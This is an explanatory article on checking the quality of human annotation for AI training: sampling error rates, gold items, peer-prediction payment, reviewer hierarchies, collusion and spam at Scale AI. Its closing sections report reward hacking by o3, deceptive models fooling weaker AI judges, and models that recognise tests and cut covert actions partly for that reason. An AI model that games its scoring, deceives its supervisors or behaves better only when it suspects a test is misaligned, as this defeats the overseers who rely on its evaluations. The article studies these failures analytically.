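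A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 typically gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 points. Doubling the sample narrows the margin to 2.75 points. In *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of 4,138 questions about World Bank reports, three people judged each of 200 sampled questions, and a majority found 189 of them fully correct. Leaving out two ties, that is 95.5%, with a 95% interval of 92% to 98%. This interval is compatible with about 80 to 330 faulty questions in the full set.

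All these figures assume that errors are independent. If one annotator misread the instructions, errors will be concentrated in that annotator's items, and a sample that happens to include few of those items will underestimate the error rate.

The right sample size also depends on what happens to a rejected batch. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI models that simulate multiplayer Minecraft, researchers inspected 20% of each batch of human preference labels. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, another annotator relabelled the entire batch. With a small sample, this rule would often mean relabelling a decent batch because the sample happened to contain too many errors.

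### Faults that seldom occur

Suppose 1% of labels have a serious fault, such as marking an answer as safe when it explains how to smuggle a weapon. The chance that a sample of $n$ items contains at least one is $1-0.99^n$. For 50 items this is about 39%, so most checks of that size would find none. A reviewer would have to check 299 items for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 3,000 if only one label in a thousand were faulty. The sample can be slightly smaller when the batch is small. If exactly five labels in a batch of 500 are faulty, 225 items are enough, but that is still nearly half the batch.

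Seeing the fault may not change whether the batch is accepted either. Under the Safe RLHF rule, a batch passes with up to five disagreements, and a dangerous mistake counts the same as a minor disagreement about which answer is more helpful. A better rule would call for further checks when certain faults appear, however good the rest of the sample is.

*LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, reports a random audit of 5,604 of its 46,700 labels, all of which experts had already reviewed. The audit led to corrections in 3.34% of the sample, or about 187 labels. Each error prompted checks of related labels, which brought the total number of changes to roughly 600, or about 1.3% of the whole set. If the audit's error rate held throughout, the set had contained about 1,560 errors, and more than half of them are probably still there. They may not matter much for a benchmark, since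 correcting the first 600 moved its scores by less than a percentage point, but even a few uncorrected labels that approve dangerous answers would matter more.

### Where to look

A random sample of a batch can miss one bad annotator. Suppose ten annotators label 50 items each, and nine of them match the researchers 97% of the time while the tenth picks answers at random. Agreement over the whole batch would still be above 92%, and the batch would pass the Safe RLHF rule about four times in five. Checking ten items from each person would probably expose the tenth annotator, who would get around five wrong.

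Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023) sampled by worker in this way in *VQA Therapy*. Twenty crowd workers outlined the part of an image that supports an answer to a question about it. In the first three days, the researchers checked ten random tasks from each worker at least three times and gave feedback. Twelve workers passed the first round without problems, 18 passed the second and all 20 passed the third. A single round of ten is a weak test, since someone who gets a tenth of their tasks wrong will have a clean sample 35% of the time. Over three rounds this falls to about 4% if the person does not improve.

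After that, the researchers checked at least ten more tasks from anyone who averaged under a minute per task, drew unusually crude outlines, or chose the options that avoided drawing much more often than others did. They also kept checking random tasks, which matters because a careless worker can have normal timings.

Sampling by risk takes this further by sending reviewers the items that look most likely to be wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. With time to review only 144 answers, a reviewer who picks at random misses 80% of the wrong ones. Ranking answers by estimated risk reduced this to 60.5%. Even a perfect ranking would miss 60%, because there were 360 wrong answers and time to review only 144.

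The risk ranking did less well at getting errors corrected, because only about 43 of the answers it selected had an error that the available evidence could straightforwardly fix. When Park and colleagues also gave weight to how severe and how fixable each error seemed, the number rose to about 102. But the new ranking never selected any of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because that kind of error is hard to fix. A manager who saw only the reviewed answers would conclude that no answers had this error.

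Sampling by risk also gives a poor estimate of overall quality, which is why Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling for estimates. About 142 of the 144 answers in the risk-ranked queue were wrong, compared with half of the full set. Targeting is also limited as a way of finding errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) found that human review aimed at likely mistakes improved labels quickly at first and then levelled off. Reviewers caught the obvious errors first, and on most datasets they caught the rest only by reviewing everything.

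A sensible compromise is to target most checks at likely errors and choose the rest at random. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI-written labels, describes a scheme that picks items in proportion to their predicted chance of error but draws 10% of the sample uniformly. If managers know each item's chance of selection, they can correct the estimate by weighting. An item with a 50% chance of selection counts as two items, and one with a 2% chance counts as fifty. The uniform draw keeps the chance of selection from falling close to zero for items that look safe.

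Random checks can support a formal guarantee. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), an AI model labels cells in tissue images by type, and experts review a random share of the labels. The guarantee covers the long-run error rate for each cell type, so any unreviewed label may still be wrong. Because the guarantee depends only on the random selection, it holds even if the images or the model's errors change over time. The method left up to 70% of the cells without expert review.

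### Gold items in practice

According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), earlier research suggests giving each worker a number of gold items equal to the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20 gold items, and someone who labels 10,000 would get 100. The pool of gold items has to be much larger than the number each worker gets, because workers start to recognise repeated items and alert one another.

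*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) asks researchers to publish how they chose their gold items, how often the items appeared and what score a worker needed. It also warns that gold items may not suit open-ended tasks such as writing, where someone has to read the result to judge it. Reviewers of open-ended work are easier to test than the workers who produce it, because managers can plant a known fault in what they review, as Byrne and colleagues did with their corrupted videos.

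The choice of items matters as much as the number. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), native speakers judged whether texts expressed inappropriate values. Each set of 50 included ten texts that an earlier screening had marked as almost certainly inappropriate, and the researchers considered a language's labels satisfactory if annotators agreed on more than 95% of these. Because all ten had the same expected answer, an annotator who marked all 50 texts as inappropriate would have got a perfect score. Two people labelled every text and a third settled differences, which would have exposed such an annotator quickly, but gold items with a mixture of answers would have done so without this second safeguard.

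### When annotators respond to the test

The arithmetic so far treats an annotator's accuracy as fixed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a principal-agent model to study annotators who choose how hard to work with the test in mind. Economists usually use this kind of model to describe an employer who cannot observe an employee's effort.

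The company first announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test. The annotator then chooses a level of effort, which the company never sees. In one version of the model, effort is the probability that the annotator considers an item instead of flipping a coin. The company looks at the annotator's answers to $n$ gold items, estimates the level of effort that best explains them, and pays the bonus if the estimate is above a pass mark. The annotator knows all this and weighs the expected pay against the effort required.

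If an honest annotator's effort stays fixed safely above the pass mark, extra gold items are very valuable because the chance of failing by bad luck shrinks exponentially as their number, $n$, grows. But as the test measures effort more accurately, the annotator can let their effort fall closer to the pass mark and still be almost certain to pass.

The paper's simplest case shows how far an annotator will go. Each gold item gives a score that varies around the annotator's effort $\theta$ with a standard deviation of one. With a bonus $W$ and a pass mark $\tau$, the expected gain from a little more effort is

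$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

per unit of effort. The annotator adds effort until this falls to the cost of adding more. The table works out an example in which one extra unit of effort costs as much as the bonus is worth.

| Gold items | Effort above the pass mark | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if effort had stayed at 0.235 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.235 | 12% | 12% |
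| 100 | 0.166 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.102 | 2% | less than 0.001% |

When the number of gold items rises from 25 to 400, the annotator uses most of the extra precision to work less carefully and still fails one time in fifty. With the same effort as before, failure would have been practically impossible. The company can restore the effort it wants by raising the pass mark, but then an annotator who is careful enough will always be working close to that mark and will sometimes lose the bonus unfairly.

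Liu and colleagues prove that, for a large class of tests, the chance of failing shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ when the company holds effort at the level it wants. No pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate across all such cases. Paying by the average result on the gold items narrows the gap to the ideal contract faster, at a rate of $1/n$, but gives the company less control over how much effort people choose.

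The model probably overstates how finely people adjust. A worker who joins a project for two days does not know the pass mark or how many gold items there are. Annotators who stay for months and compare notes might behave much more like the model's annotators. In either case, a larger test does not make up for a poorly chosen pass mark.

### What makes a good gold item

Two criteria for gold items follow from the model. First, the correct answer should be certain. If thoughtful people would split evenly over a pair of answers, a wrong response doesn't show whether the annotator made an effort. Liu and colleagues give the example of two long, similar answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Second, gold items should look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognize them and save their effort for them.

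These criteria conflict because items whose answers are certain tend to be easier than ordinary ones. A score on gold items will therefore usually overstate the annotator's accuracy on the rest. Measuring the gap requires a spot check of the ordinary work.

To find suitable items cheaply, Liu and colleagues take the pairs for which a reward model's predicted probability is closest to 0 or 1, and suggest that human experts filter them further. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. But this method selects items that are easy for an AI model, so an annotator who pastes every task into a chatbot would probably get a perfect score. Items on which experts agree and models are often wrong would catch this better, though they are more expensive to find.

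Liu and colleagues tested the second criterion on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Ninety annotators each saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold items looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer to get the bonus. In one case, that answer explained how to humiliate a former partner online. Survey researchers often use such instructions to check attention, but the instructions are easy to spot and do not test judgement.

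The researchers compared accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of gold item separated better annotators from worse ones. The gap between the two groups was about four points wider with the disguised kind, but with 45 people in each condition and seven answers from each person, chance alone could easily shift that difference by five points or more. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Two gold items are also very few, since a person choosing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

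### The same arithmetic for AI models

Developers who test AI models before release rely on samples too, and find the average much easier to measure than the exceptions. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to the old one's. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how to combine a cheap rater, who judges everything, with an expensive one, who judges a random share $p$. For a fixed budget, the most accurate estimate of the average comes from

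$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{expert}}}\cdot\frac{d}{v-d}}$$

where the $c$ terms are the costs per item, $d$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' verdicts, and $v$ is the variance of the expert's verdicts. If the expert costs twenty times as much, prefers each model half the time and disagrees with the cheap rater on 10% of items, the expert should judge about 18% of them. If they disagree on only 5%, the share falls to about 11%. The expert can do so little because the only job left is to measure the cheap rater's bias.

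Sampling does not work for rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests usually involve hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, but a billion queries would produce about 10,000 such failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling takes too much computing. It attributes such failures partly to training, which minimises the average error and can leave very bad behaviour on a few unusual inputs.

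AI developers can put the same query to a model thousands of times or read off the probability of a particular answer, which managers of annotators can't do. Jones and colleagues use this to measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, even if it has never produced one. They take the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, the forecasts underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method also assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

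*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach. It uses signals from inside the model to identify half-finished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shifts computation towards them. This resembles sampling by risk, but the method keeps track of the probabilities, so it still produces an estimate of how common the failure is.

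All these methods depend on someone defining the failure in advance and recognising it when it appears. Jones and colleagues could look for telltale words in answers about dangerous chemicals. In the file-opening example, the spot check worked because the researcher knew to try "/safedir_old". A researcher who did not know about that kind of flaw would have approved the label, and would have wrongly approved more labels like it in a larger sample.

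## Keeping annotators and reviewers honest

Managers use checks both to measure quality and to decide what people earn. Tying pay to a check gives people a reason to be careful, but also a reason to look for an easier way to pass. Comparing annotators with one another is the cheapest check for a company, because no expert has to look at the work, but it is also the easiest to cheat.

### Paying people to agree

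Suppose two annotators compare the same pairs of AI answers, and each earns $1 whenever their labels match. If both read carefully and each picks the better answer 84% of the time, they match on about 73% of pairs. If both simply pick the longer answer, they match on every pair and avoid the reading. Now suppose one reads carefully while the other goes by length. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and careful reading is equally accurate whichever answer is longer, they match on only about 57% of pairs, and the careful annotator still has to do the reading. That annotator would earn more with less work by going by length too.

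*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes something similar in a university class of 83 students. They used a tool called CrowdGrader to grade one another's homework, five submissions each, and part of their own mark depended on how closely their grades matched the consensus. The early assignments were easy, so many submissions deserved full marks. As the course went on, more students gave full marks to everything, and by the 13th assignment 60% did. Students who still graded carefully got low marks for their reviewing because they disagreed with the consensus. The instructor announced a new procedure to penalise grade inflation, which then declined sharply for one assignment. But the procedure was hastily designed and did not work, and the students went back to inflating grades.

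Economists have tried to fix the problems with paying annotators for agreement by using peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for reports that help predict what others report. One version pays for a match on the same item, minus the rate at which the two people's labels would match on unrelated items, so annotators gain nothing by always giving the same label. In the table, the better answer is equally likely to appear on the left or the right.

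| What the two annotators do | Matching labels | After subtracting chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 73% | 23 points |
| One reads, one picks the longer answer | 57% | 7 points |
| Both pick the longer answer | 100% | 50 points |
| Both always pick the left-hand answer | 100% | 0 points |

Picking the longer answer still pays more than twice as much as reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no peer-prediction scheme can guarantee that careful work pays best unless its designer already knows how careful judgements are distributed. People can coordinate on something they see at a glance, such as an item's length, its formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes. A scheme that uses only their reports cannot distinguish this coordination from careful judgement.

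De Alfaro and colleagues considered such coordination and thought it implausible. They proposed a scheme that rewards students both for agreeing and for giving varied grades. They assumed that students would respond only to a submission's quality, because grading by any other rule would give some students' own work a low grade for no good reason, and those students would object. That argument is reasonable for a class but not for data labelling, because annotators do not own the answers they judge and so lose nothing when everyone prefers the longer one.

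### Checks by someone who knows the answer

De Alfaro and colleagues' first supervised scheme is flat, with a single instructor who grades some of the submissions, as the top tier would in a data operation. Let $q$ be the true quality of an item on a scale from 0 to 10, and let $p$ be the chance that the top tier grades it. If the top tier grades the item, a reviewer loses $\alpha$ times the squared difference between their grade and the top tier's. Otherwise, the reviewer loses $\alpha$ times the squared difference between their grade and the other reviewers' average. Reading an item properly takes effort $C$.

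Suppose all the other reviewers give the item a grade $D$ without reading it. A reviewer who copies them incurs a loss only when the top tier checks, so the expected loss is $\alpha p(D-q)^2$. A reviewer who reads the item learns the true grade $q$, but reporting it would mean disagreeing with everyone else whenever the top tier doesn't check. The best compromise is to report $(1-p)D + pq$, which reduces the expected loss to $\alpha p(1-p)(D-q)^2$.

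Reading therefore saves $\alpha p^2(D-q)^2$ and is worth the effort if this is more than $C$. To make it worthwhile whenever the crowd is wrong by $\sigma$ points or more, the top tier has to check with probability

$$p > \sqrt{\frac{C}{\alpha\sigma^2}}$$

Because $p$ is squared, halving the checking requires penalties four times as large. If the bound is met, the crowd's grade moves towards the truth in steps, because each reviewer's compromise shifts the average for the others. With $p$ at 0.5 and everyone giving 10 to an item worth 6, the best response is 8. Once everyone gives 8, the best response is 7. The formula also shows why the early, easy assignments were a bad start for the class. When nearly everything deserves about the same grade, a guess is seldom far wrong, so reviewers have little reason to read the work.

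For a typical class, de Alfaro and colleagues assume that reviewing counts for a quarter of the final grade, that a review takes five minutes, and that students could otherwise spend that time improving their homework. They want grades accurate to within one point, which puts the bound at 0.5. If each of 100 students reviews five submissions, the instructor can reach that by grading 13 submissions, because each student then has about an even chance of having reviewed at least one of those 13.

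However, the example seems optimistic because it compares the effort of one review with a review grade that covers all five. If students count the full 25 minutes, the bound rises to 1.12, and no amount of checking is enough.

Even on the generous reading, the top tier's work grows with the workforce. That tier would have to grade about 130 items per round for 1,000 reviewers and about 1,300 for 10,000. At five minutes each, 1,300 items would take more than 100 hours.

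### What happened in real classes

The flat scheme was partially tested when CrowdGrader later let instructors and teaching assistants grade submissions alongside the students. In classes of at least 50 students, de Alfaro and colleagues counted those who gave full marks to everything they reviewed. Without instructor grading, 24.3% of students did this, across 93 assignments and 8,190 submissions. With instructor grading, 11.3% did, across 31 assignments and 3,781 submissions.

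The comparison was not randomised, because instructors chose whether to use the option. Those who did may have taught different subjects, set harder homework or cared more about grading. The earlier group also included the class in which cheating had become the norm. Some of the remaining full marks were deserved. Instructors came within 5% of the top grade in 62.7% of the cases they checked and within 10% in 73.3%. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion "effectively ceased", but that is too strong, because more than a quarter of the top grades instructors checked still looked too high to them. Still, the results make it plausible that a modest amount of grading from above changes how people behave.

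### A tree of reviewers

De Alfaro and colleagues keep the top tier's work from growing by arranging the reviewers in a tree, with the instructor at the top and the submissions at the bottom. Everyone in between does the same job, grading submissions. Each reviewer shares one submission with the person directly above and loses money based on the squared difference between their two grades. Nobody knows in advance which submission is shared.

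The proof that people do best by grading honestly starts at the top of the hierarchy and moves down one tier at a time. The instructor gives true grades. People in the next tier cannot tell which of their items the instructor will also grade, so they do best by grading all of them truthfully. The tier below them then has truthful people above it, so the same reasoning applies there, and so on to the bottom.

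Effort changes the calculation, because an honest grade takes work. Let $H$ be the cost of grading an item honestly, $D$ the cost of cheating on it (no longer the crowd's grade), and $P$ the penalty if the person above finds out. If each person grades $K$ items, the chance that any one of them is the shared item is $1/K$. Honesty pays if the expected penalty exceeds the effort saved:

$$\frac{P}{K} > H - D \quad\text{or}\quad P > K(H-D)$$

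If cheating saves $2.50 of effort on an item and $K$ is 5, the penalty has to be more than $12.50. The same minimum applies to cheating on all five items, because that saves $12.50 and is certain to be caught.

The hierarchy leaves the person at the top with very little to grade. If there are 10,000 items and each person grades five, the bottom tier has 2,000 reviewers, the tiers above it have 400, 80, 16 and 4, and the person at the top grades four items. About a fifth of the reviewers work above the bottom tier, however large the operation becomes.

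De Alfaro and colleagues report no test of the tree, so the case for it rests on its assumptions. One is that a disagreement reveals cheating, which is often false for preference labels. If annotators and the people above them each pick the better answer 84% of the time, honest annotators will disagree with their superior on 27% of shared items, while annotators who guess at random will disagree on 50%. Because guessing raises the chance of a disagreement by only 23 percentage points, the penalty in the example has to rise from $12.50 to about $54. Honest annotators would then lose an average of about $14.50 on every five items through ordinary disagreement, and the company would have to raise their pay to compensate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, note that in most real applications people cannot end up owing money for their work, which rules out the harshest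 penalties.

A more serious assumption is that the person at the top knows the truth. The proof uses this assumption only to fix what the next tier should aim for. If the instructor's grades were consistently wrong, every step of the proof would still hold, and everyone would do best by giving the same wrong grades. The tree rewards people for predicting the person above them. Suppose the researcher at the top of the file-opening example had not known about the security hole and preferred short code. Reviewers who worked this out would label Answer A as better, and so would annotators who learned to predict the reviewers. They would all agree on every shared item, and nobody in the operation would have a financial reason to mention "/safedir_old".

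Random mistakes by a superior do less damage than consistent ones. They lead to some unfair penalties, but they cancel out on average, so they don't change which grade is best to give. If a reviewer in the middle of the tree always adds a point for a confident tone, however, the five people below will benefit from adding it too. That reviewer's own superior can notice the habit only on the single item the two share, and only if the superior doesn't have the same habit.

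### Whether comparing people with one another helps at all

The flat scheme uses the top tier's grade when there is one and otherwise falls back on other reviewers' grades. Gao and colleagues asked whether this fallback is better than comparing people with a trusted judgement on a random share of items and paying them a fixed amount for the rest.

In the earlier example, suppose an annotator earns $1 for matching an expert who is always right, and reading an item carefully takes effort worth six cents to the annotator. A careful annotator matches the expert 84% of the time, and one who judges by length matches 60% of the time, so careful reading adds an average of 24 cents per checked item. If unchecked items pay a fixed amount, careful reading is worth the effort once the expert checks a quarter of the items, whatever the other annotators do, because the average gain across all items is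 then six cents.

Now suppose unchecked items pay $1 for agreeing with another annotator instead. Two annotators who both judge by length earn $1 on every unchecked item, while two who both read earn 73 cents on average. For honest work to pay better, the expert has to check about 65% of the items, more than twice as many as without paying for agreement.

Gao and colleagues prove that the amount of checking cannot go down in this way under any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined if people share a low-effort signal of this kind. The same is true of the flat scheme of de Alfaro and colleagues. If $C/(\alpha\sigma^2)$ is 0.25, the top tier has to check half the items. Without the comparison between reviewers, reading would save $\alpha p(D-q)^2$, and checking a quarter would be enough. De Alfaro and colleagues keep the comparison partly because they think it spreads the instructor's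 influence to students who are not checked directly. It does so once most students are honest, since a lazy student then disagrees with almost everyone. But the comparison reinforces whatever the majority is already doing, so if a class has started to cheat, it helps the cheating continue.

Xu and colleagues replied that peer prediction does not always make things worse. They measured a scheme by its spot-check equivalence, the share of items a manager would have to check against the truth to motivate people equally well. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, they paid each worker for every other worker they outscored. At a fairly high level of effort, several peer-prediction schemes motivated workers as well as checking slightly under half of the tasks would. Simply paying for agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%.

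The two papers differ partly over payment. Gao and colleagues hold the reward for passing a check fixed, while Xu and colleagues point out that a company could do fewer checks and pay more for each one passed. The larger difference is in how lazy workers behave. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, they answer at random and so seldom agree with anyone, which makes agreement good evidence of effort. In Gao and colleagues' model, they all respond to the same low-effort signal and agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues also assume that people truthfully report what they see.

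For preference labels, the model with the low-effort signal seems closer to reality, because length, formatting and a confident tone are visible at a glance in almost any AI answer. Xu and colleagues concede that it is easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true, and that annotators who do the easier thing may teach a model to make things up. Their simulations also show that peer prediction is weakest when annotators generally put in little effort, which is when a manager most needs help. Agreement between annotators is still useful for finding confusing items and unclear instructions, but it is risky as a basis for pay.

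### Getting more from each check

If a company relies on trusted checks to motivate people, it will want to use as few as possible. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, show that it can use considerably fewer checks if the chance of a check depends on the label a person gives. Their model has only two possible grades, and people earn a reward only when a trusted grader checks their work and agrees with it.

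Suppose annotators mark AI answers as safe or unsafe, 80% of the answers are safe, and every judge, including the expert, is right 90% of the time. A lazy annotator will mark everything as safe, because that usually matches the expert's label. Suppose also that annotators earn a reward when the expert checks their label and agrees, and that this reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading an answer. If the expert checks all labels at the same rate, that rate has to be 50% to make reading worthwhile. Zarkoob and colleagues would instead check about 10% of the "safe" labels and 29% of the "unsafe" ones. Lazy annotators would then seldom earn the reward, because the expert would seldom check their labels. The expert would look at 18% of the items with three annotators per item, and 23% with ten, instead of half.

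The saving depends on sometimes ignoring an available expert judgement when paying annotators. If one annotator's "unsafe" label triggers an expert review, the company must not automatically use the expert's verdict to set the pay of the two who said "safe", because that would make it profitable again to guess "safe" without doing the work.

The scheme has a drawback that the model leaves out. The most damaging mistakes in this example are dangerous answers that annotators marked as safe. But "safe" is the common label, so a company that followed the formula would check it less often and have its expert mainly review answers marked as dangerous. Checks that motivate people efficiently can be bad at finding errors, so a company may need some checks for each purpose.

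### When the reviewer helps to hide the fault

All these schemes assume that people act separately, but in a hierarchy a reviewer and an annotator can collude. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) studies this with an example similar to a spot check. A worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The employer can see only that the pieces have arrived, so a supervisor samples them and reports how many are faulty.

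A supervisor who earns a fixed wage and cannot make private deals gains nothing by lying, so the employer can rely on the supervisor's reports and cut the worker's pay when the sample is poor. But if they can make private deals and the cut is $15, the worker could offer the supervisor $5 to report a clean sample. The worker would be $10 better off, the supervisor would be $5 better off, and the employer would pay full price for bad work. In Tirole's basic case, this makes the supervisor useless because the supervisor always reports that the work is fine, and an employer who expected this would not hire one.

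Tirole expects most of these hidden payments to be favours rather than money. He cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier of a French public agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and it was very hard to get reliable information from them. Reviewers who used to be annotators, work with the same people every day and may need their goodwill are in a similar position, and their leniency is often unplanned.

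An employer can have a third party recheck some of the supervisor's reports. If the supervisor and annotator gain $15 from a false report and the third party rechecks 5% of reports, the penalty has to exceed $300 to deter them. A company could hardly fine an annotator that much, but losing a steady job might cost both of them more than $300.

Tirole also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which helps explain why organisations bring in outside auditors and move officials around. Assigning work to reviewers at random and hiding annotators' names would also make these deals harder to keep, but reviewers could then no longer learn an annotator's weaknesses and help correct them.

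How tempting it is for an annotator and reviewer to collude also depends on where the deducted money goes. In the video-captioning project, each dollar taken from the annotator went to the reviewer, so a false verdict could not raise their combined earnings and could only spare the reviewer the work of redoing captions. If the company had kept the deductions, a false verdict that avoided one would have left the pair with extra money to share.

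The same reasoning applies to the vendor, because the developer mostly sees the finished data. A vendor that finds bad work after paying for it can absorb the cost or deliver the work anyway. The developer therefore needs its own checks, even if the vendor's reviewers are conscientious.

### Spam at Scale AI

The best-documented recent case concerns Scale AI, which worked for Google until Meta paid $14 billion for a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by the Futurism journalist Landymore, summarises an Inc. magazine report from that month, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, a programme meant to employ experts to help train Google's models received large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and explanations that workers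 had generated with a chatbot.

Many of the people responsible still got paid. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work said that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that there were too few people to track down the spammers. The manager also said that the team that assigned workers once sent 800 spammers to a single project. Some people the company removed later came back.

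A Scale AI spokesperson disputed the account, saying that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and the statement are partly compatible, since a company can receive a lot of spam and still filter out most of it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the spam reached Google. The manager's complaint about the shortage of checkers matters most for the theory, because no realistic penalty makes careful work worthwhile when the chance of a check is close to zero.

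The company's countermeasures were crude. It told staff in memos to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which also shut out honest workers there. It advised supervisors to run submissions through a program that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

Such programs make mistakes, and when most workers are honest, many of the accusations can be false. Suppose 10% of 1,000 submissions come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 80 chatbot submissions and 45 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations will be false. Scale AI seems to have run into this problem. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of the company's working documents open to anyone with the link. Some labelled workers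 as "cheating", and others listed people the company had "mistakenly banned".

A reviewer who looks can see spam, but work from a good chatbot may be better than the annotator's own and pass review, even though the developer paid for human judgement. If many annotators use the same chatbot, they will also agree closely with one another, and a company that pays for agreement will reward them for it.

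### Models that learn to pass the check

AI models in training face a version of the same incentive. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. Sometimes it starts with the annotators. If they save effort by choosing longer answers, a model trained on their labels will exploit that shortcut by writing at length.

Models also find shortcuts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could see how the first set would be scored. An annotator who knows exactly what a reviewer checks has a similar advantage.

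A supervisor who is much less capable than the worker is especially easy to mislead. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested AI judges on answers from models trained to deceive. When the deceptive models were five to twenty times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones, and preferred deceptive answers to honest ones.

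Qiu and colleagues' remedy is peer prediction, which scores a model's answer without requiring anyone to know which answer is right. A small model, the expert, estimates the probability that one model will give a particular answer. It is then shown a second model's answer to the same question and estimates again. The second model's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of the estimated probability. If the estimate rises from 25% to 50%, the score is 0.69, and if it doesn't change, the score is zero.

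Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its truthfulness through malicious training and retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also became more resistant to deception as the models grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size.

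The problem of low-effort signals remains. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers earn the most, but in their model each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. Gao and colleagues criticised this assumption. Models trained on similar text share many misconceptions, so an answer that repeats a common mistake can predict other models' answers very well. Copies of the same model could also settle on a shared rule without communicating, which would be much harder for a group of annotators. The experiments show that peer prediction can undo one kind of implanted deception, but they are weaker evidence about models that have learned to exploit the scoring rule itself.

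Reviewers in the tree have a reason to grade honestly only because they don't know which item the person above will see. A reviewer who knew would grade that one carefully and skip the other four. Gold items are disguised for the same reason. AI models can often recognise a test, and there is evidence that this changes their behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. o3's rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising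 the tests more often.

A company that employs annotators can get around this by choosing which items to check after the work is finished, when it is too late for anyone to take extra care. Developers can do the same by sampling what a model has already done for real users. The sample shows how the model behaves when it has no particular reason to suspect a test, though a model that believes someone may always be watching could still behave differently in the rare cases where it thinks nobody is. This method also finds failures only after they have happened to users.

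## How reviewers and annotators defer to each other

Review can also fail when everyone is honest and works hard. Reviewers tend to accept the label they are shown, and annotators gradually learn to give the labels their reviewers seem to want. Both habits make the two tiers agree more often, so a manager who watches the agreement rate will think the work is improving.

Reviewers' habit of deferring to annotators is a form of anchoring, in which an answer someone has already seen influences their own judgement. The annotator is usually competent and the answer sensible, so following it is often right. It is hard to find out how often the reviewer would have reached a different answer alone.

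### Correcting a draft

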